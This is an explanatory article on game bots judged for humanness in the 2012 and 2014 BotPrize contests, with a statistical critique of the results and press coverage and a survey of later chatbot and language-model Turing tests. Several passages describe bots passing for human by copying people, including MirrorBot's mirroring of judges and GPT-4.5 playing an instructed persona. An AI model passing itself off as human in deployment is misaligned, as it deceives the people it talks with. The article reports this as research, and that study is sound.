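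General-purpose AI models no longer need recordings of a particular level to play it. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes how models such as GPT-6 can play 2D and 3D games after a brief instruction, using the same screen and controls as people, and can improve over repeated attempts. But a bot that plays this way won't necessarily move like a person.

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) measured the skill of Super Mario Bros bots separately from their similarity to people. They trained bots by reinforcement learning and tested them on 1,000 levels the bots had never seen, counting a level as won if one of ten tries succeeded. A bot rewarded for collecting coins won 20.2 percent of the test levels after training on 100 levels, and 85.5 percent after training on 50,000. But on average, the bots trained on rewards chose the same action as a person in only 1.5 percent of recorded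 situations.

Further training on human recordings raised this to 32.4 percent. Bots that learned only from the recordings reached 39.7 percent but were not as good at the game. The measure is strict because it counts a different move as a mismatch even if another person might well have made it. Arimura and colleagues did not have people watch the bots and judge whether they looked human.

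## The 2012 result, its coverage and later tests

UT^2 won two contests in 2012. The first was the Humanlike Bot Competition at the IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence, held in Brisbane in June. In *Botprize and Unreal Tournament 2004 Research*, Schrum calls it "essentially the same competition" as the BotPrize. UT Austin's news page *Jacob Schrum* dates the first notice of the win to 14 August.

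The university's announcement gives no scores and says only that UT^2 was the first winner of the contest to pass for human more often than half of the human players did. Its rating was probably below 50 percent, because Miikkulainen told UT Austin after the BotPrize that this level "was finally reached last week".

In their slides for the Brisbane contest, shortly before they won the grand prize, Schrum and colleagues reviewed the results from 2008 to 2011 and wrote "Bot humanness is still low!" and "Humans are not very human either!"

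The BotPrize followed in September, with six bots and four people, who also did the judging. Schrum and colleagues give ratings for all six bots but the number of judgments for only the two winners. The other counts in this table are the smallest that produce the published percentages.

| Bot | Humanness rating (%) | "Human" judgments |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorBot | 52.2 | 12 of 23 |
| UT^2 | 51.9 | 14 of 27 |
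| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0 | 9 of 25 |
| NeuroBot | 26.1 | 6 of 23 |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7 | 5 of 23 |
| AMISBot | 16.0 | 4 of 25 |

These counts add up to 50 "human" judgments out of 146, or 34.2 percent. New Atlas' *More human than human* gives the same average for bots, so the counts are probably right.

New Atlas puts the human average at 41.4 percent, while the university says 40. The difference may come from pooling all the judgments in one case and averaging the four people's ratings in the other. Two of the four people scored above 50 percent, and the better of them, at 53.3, was the most convincing player in the contest, human or bot. For the overall average to be near 40, the other two must have averaged only about 26 to 31 percent, less than the third-placed bot. So UT^2 beat the human average because two people did very badly.

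The native bots did well again. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Two Teams Win the BotPrize* (2012) put them at about 37 percent, slightly ahead of ICE-CIG2012. Another reader noticed that the ranking of the four people by humanness was the exact reverse of their ranking as judges, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. It might mean that the people who took the judging most seriously were also hiding from other judges by acting like bots, but four people are too few to say.

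### How MirrorBot copied its opponents

Mihai Polceanu, a Romanian doctoral student working in Brest, France, built MirrorBot. It copied whoever was in front of it, whereas UT^2 replayed movements that its team had recorded in advance.

*The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* (Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, 2016) explains how MirrorBot copied other players. MirrorBot treats every opponent as unaggressive until that opponent fires a harmful weapon straight at it, even if the shot misses. When it meets an unaggressive player, it records the player's aim, movement, shots, jumps, crouches and choice of weapon. It then plays these back after a short delay, which matches the time a person needs to take in what they see. It swaps left with right and forward with backward, so if the player steps to their own left, MirrorBot steps to its right and stays opposite them, and if the player comes closer,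 it backs away by the same amount.

This suited the judging game well. The judging gun does no ordinary damage, so a judge who stood watching, or who fired the gun and missed on purpose, still counted as unaggressive under MirrorBot's rule. In 2010 at least one judge had marked UT^2 as a bot for ignoring a deliberate miss. MirrorBot would have responded by copying the judge's own human movements.

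Most of the time, though, MirrorBot navigated and fought without mirroring anybody, using default behaviour that Polceanu had tuned by hand over a long period. It walked to a random spot near each navpoint rather than to its exact position, which hid the straight lines typical of bots. It also looked towards the second navpoint ahead, so it seemed to anticipate corners. Polceanu (2013) argues in *MirrorBot* that mirroring made the bot seem more human, but the contest didn't include a version without mirroring for comparison.

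A later experiment supports the general idea. In *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection*, Müller and colleagues (2023) reduced the Turing test to a minimal form of interaction and found that bots could escape detection by imitating past interactions.

### Fourteen judgments out of 27

If each bot had received one fewer "human" judgment, UT^2 would have scored 13 out of 27 (48.1 percent) and MirrorBot 11 out of 23 (47.8 percent). Neither would have won the grand prize.

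UT^2's rating of 14 out of 27 comes from a small sample of judgments, and a longer contest could have produced a different rating. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the long-run rating, runs from about 34 to 69 percent. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the judgments were independent, but four people made all of them, about seven each. If one of the four was inclined to say "human", several judgments would shift together.

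If UT^2 were only as convincing as the average person in the contest, with a long-run rating of 41.4 percent, it would still get 14 or more "human" judgments out of 27 about 18 percent of the time. The contest therefore can't show that UT^2 seemed *more* human than people did, though matching them would already have been a big improvement on earlier years.

Miikkulainen said of the 50 percent level that "it's not a fluke". That is reasonable if he meant that the bot had really improved. The two winners together got 26 "human" judgments out of 50 (52 percent), against 24 out of 96 (25 percent) for the other four bots. Picking out the two best bots after the event exaggerates the gap, but luck alone is still unlikely to explain it. The win at the earlier contest also suggests real improvement. However, UT^2's score of 14 out of 27 is almost no evidence that it would usually score above 50 percent.

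### What the press made of it

The university said in its headline that the bots had passed the Turing test, and in its release it described the test as a measure of "machine sentience". Turing, however, had meant the test to avoid questions such as whether a machine is sentient.

Other outlets mostly focused on the comparison with people. Popular Science's *Artificially Intelligent Gamer Bots Convince Judges They're More Human Than Humans* (2012) called the bots' 52 percent "way higher" than the human average. HuffPost UK's *BotPrize 2012* (2012) called the bots "officially" more human than human. UT Austin's *A New Computer Game 'Bot' Acts Just Like a Real Person* (2012) said that Miikkulainen's team had taken first place, but did not mention MirrorBot. It also said that BBC News had covered the story.

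The 52 percent is the share of judgments that called UT^2 human. A judge could meet the same bot in several matches and call it human in one and a bot in the next. If two judges had called UT^2 human seven times each, and the other two had called it a bot seven times and six times, the rating would have been 14 out of 27, but the bot would have convinced only half of the judges. GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test* therefore makes a common mistake when it says that the bots had convinced "over half their flesh-and-blood opponents". Discover's *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* (2012) more accurately says that people mistook the bots for humans "more than half the time".

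New Scientist's *Mimicry beats consciousness in gaming's Turing test* (2012) was more careful than most coverage because it distinguished the contest from the original Turing test, which it said might still be too hard for software. But it also said the winners had almost twice the score of any earlier bot, which is too generous if New Atlas is right that the previous best was 37.5 percent, in 2011. It reported that evolution had bred "even more human-like" strategies, though UT^2's evolving networks were not rewarded for seeming human.

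The "consciousness" in New Scientist's headline refers to NeuroBot, which Zafeirios Fountas of Imperial College London based on a leading model of human consciousness. NeuroBot came a close second in 2011 but finished fourth in 2012. Fountas blamed technical limits that had forced him to remove 20 per cent of its simulated neurons, so the result is weak evidence for or against the model. Conscious-Robots, built on similar ideas, had beaten UT^2 in 2010.

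Hingston, the contest's creator, did not share the enthusiasm for the Turing comparison. He told New Scientist he was not claiming that the bots' ability to appear human made them intelligent. He had taken the same position in 2009, before any bot had come close to winning.

### Should people have scored 100 percent?

io9's *How did this game bot score higher than humans*, now on the Gizmodo site, called the result "a serious problem". Human players should have scored 100 percent, it argued, so two bots that outscored them had done better than 100 percent at being human, which is impossible.

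People would score 100 percent only if the judges always recognised them. Judges that good would presumably recognise the bots too, so the bots would score close to zero. If a bot imitated people perfectly, judges could not tell it from a person, and the bot and the people should get the same rating on average. For example, if the judges said "human" 40 percent of the time, both should average 40 percent.

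io9 was right that the judges did badly at recognising people. One would expect low human scores in a contest with good bots, but most of the bots in this one were not that good. The judges called people human 41.4 percent of the time and bots human 34.2 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right in 53.6 percent of cases, barely better than chance.

The Slashdot reader who reported the native bots' score made a better objection, asking how judges could be expected to spot bots designed to seem human if they can hardly tell people from the bots that came with the game. This makes the 50 percent mark look less impressive, since the native bots scored within about five points of the human average. Still, the two winners scored some 15 points higher than the native bots, while every entry in 2010 had scored lower than the native bots.

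### The 2014 contest

The organisers promised a harder challenge for the following year, but the next BotPrize took place in 2014. It kept the judgments that players made during the game and added a second set from people who watched. A player's final score was the plain average of the two percentages. These are the results that Polceanu and colleagues took from the contest's website:

| Player | Judged in the game (%) | Judged by watching (%) | Final score (%) |
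|---|---|---|---|
| Xenija (human) | 17.1 | 82.4 | 49.7 |
| MirrorBot | 20.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Player (human) | 19.3 | 63.2 | 41.2 |
| tmchojo (human) | 17.8 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| NizorBot | 11.8 | 70.6 | 41.2 |
| BotTracker | 20.1 | 59.1 | 39.6 |
| CCBot | 6.2 | 70.6 | 38.4 |
| Juan CVC (human) | 12.4 | 61.9 | 37.1 |
| OvGUBot | 10.5 | 60.9 | 35.7 |
| ADANN | 8.4 | 47.6 | 28.0 |

No human or bot reached 50 percent. MirrorBot, unchanged since 2012, again came first among the bots and beat three of the four people, which makes it much less likely that its first win was luck. UT^2 does not appear in the results, so its 2012 win was never retested in the same way.

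Spectators rated players about five times as high as people in the game did. Polceanu and colleagues take this as evidence that humanness depends on context, but they don't explain why the gap is so large. They do explain a smaller effect, saying that even people looked like bots on one low-gravity map because they spent most of their time gliding through the air, with few chances to do anything complicated.

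The ratings from watching seem to rest on few votes. They match simple fractions such as 14/17 for Xenija and 11/15 for MirrorBot, so two more "human" votes out of the 15 would have put MirrorBot ahead of Xenija on that measure. On average, the people scored slightly higher than the bots on both measures, with 16.6 percent to 12.8 in the game and 68.0 to 63.6 from watching.

NizorBot, the runner-up among the bots, had an evolved design like UT^2's, but people took part in its evolution. It started from rules based on an expert player, and evolution adjusted 26 numbers, such as how much health to risk and which weapons to prefer. At intervals the program paused so that an expert could watch a video of the best bot so far and mark the features that looked most human. The program then froze the numbers behind those features and went on changing the rest.

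Polceanu and colleagues argue that a fixed pass mark of 50 percent makes no sense when no human can reach it, and that bots should be compared with the people in the same contest. They built the two best bots, so they had an interest in this argument, but the 2014 scores support it. Compared with the people in each contest, MirrorBot did about as well in 2014 as in 2012, even though it won the grand prize only once.

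### Language catches up

After the 2012 win, Miikkulainen told New Scientist that intelligence has several components and that the bots had dealt with one of them. "In terms of spatial reasoning, it is possible to act human," he said, but "language is a much bigger problem".

"Spatial reasoning" overstates what is involved in replaying human recordings. In the later navigation tests, people could still identify some bots as bots even though they navigated well.

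He was right about language at the time. At the 2012 Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test for chatbots, the programs did not fool a single judge, according to Slashdot's *Inside the 2012 Loebner Prize* (2012). Owano (2012), in *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize*, reports that in a bigger test at Bletchley Park in June, 30 judges talked by text with 25 hidden humans and five programs. The winner, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped excuse gaps in its knowledge and English. It passed for human about 29 percent of the time.

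In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, had judges talk by text for five minutes with either a person or a program. The judges took GPT-4, a large language model, for human 54 percent of the time, and real people 67 percent of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, got 22 percent. As in the BotPrize, the judges rated one partner at a time, and GPT-4's score was almost the same as UT^2's. But here the people scored clearly higher than the machine.

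Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's set-up in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge talked with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then had to decide which was the human. The judges chose GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of its conversations, significantly more often than chance, and so picked the real person in only 27 percent. These percentages differ from the BotPrize humanness ratings, in which a bot's score could rise without the human score falling.

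GPT-4.5 got this result when instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges chose it only 36 percent of the time when it was not given a character. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time when it was instructed to play the same character, which was not significantly different from chance.
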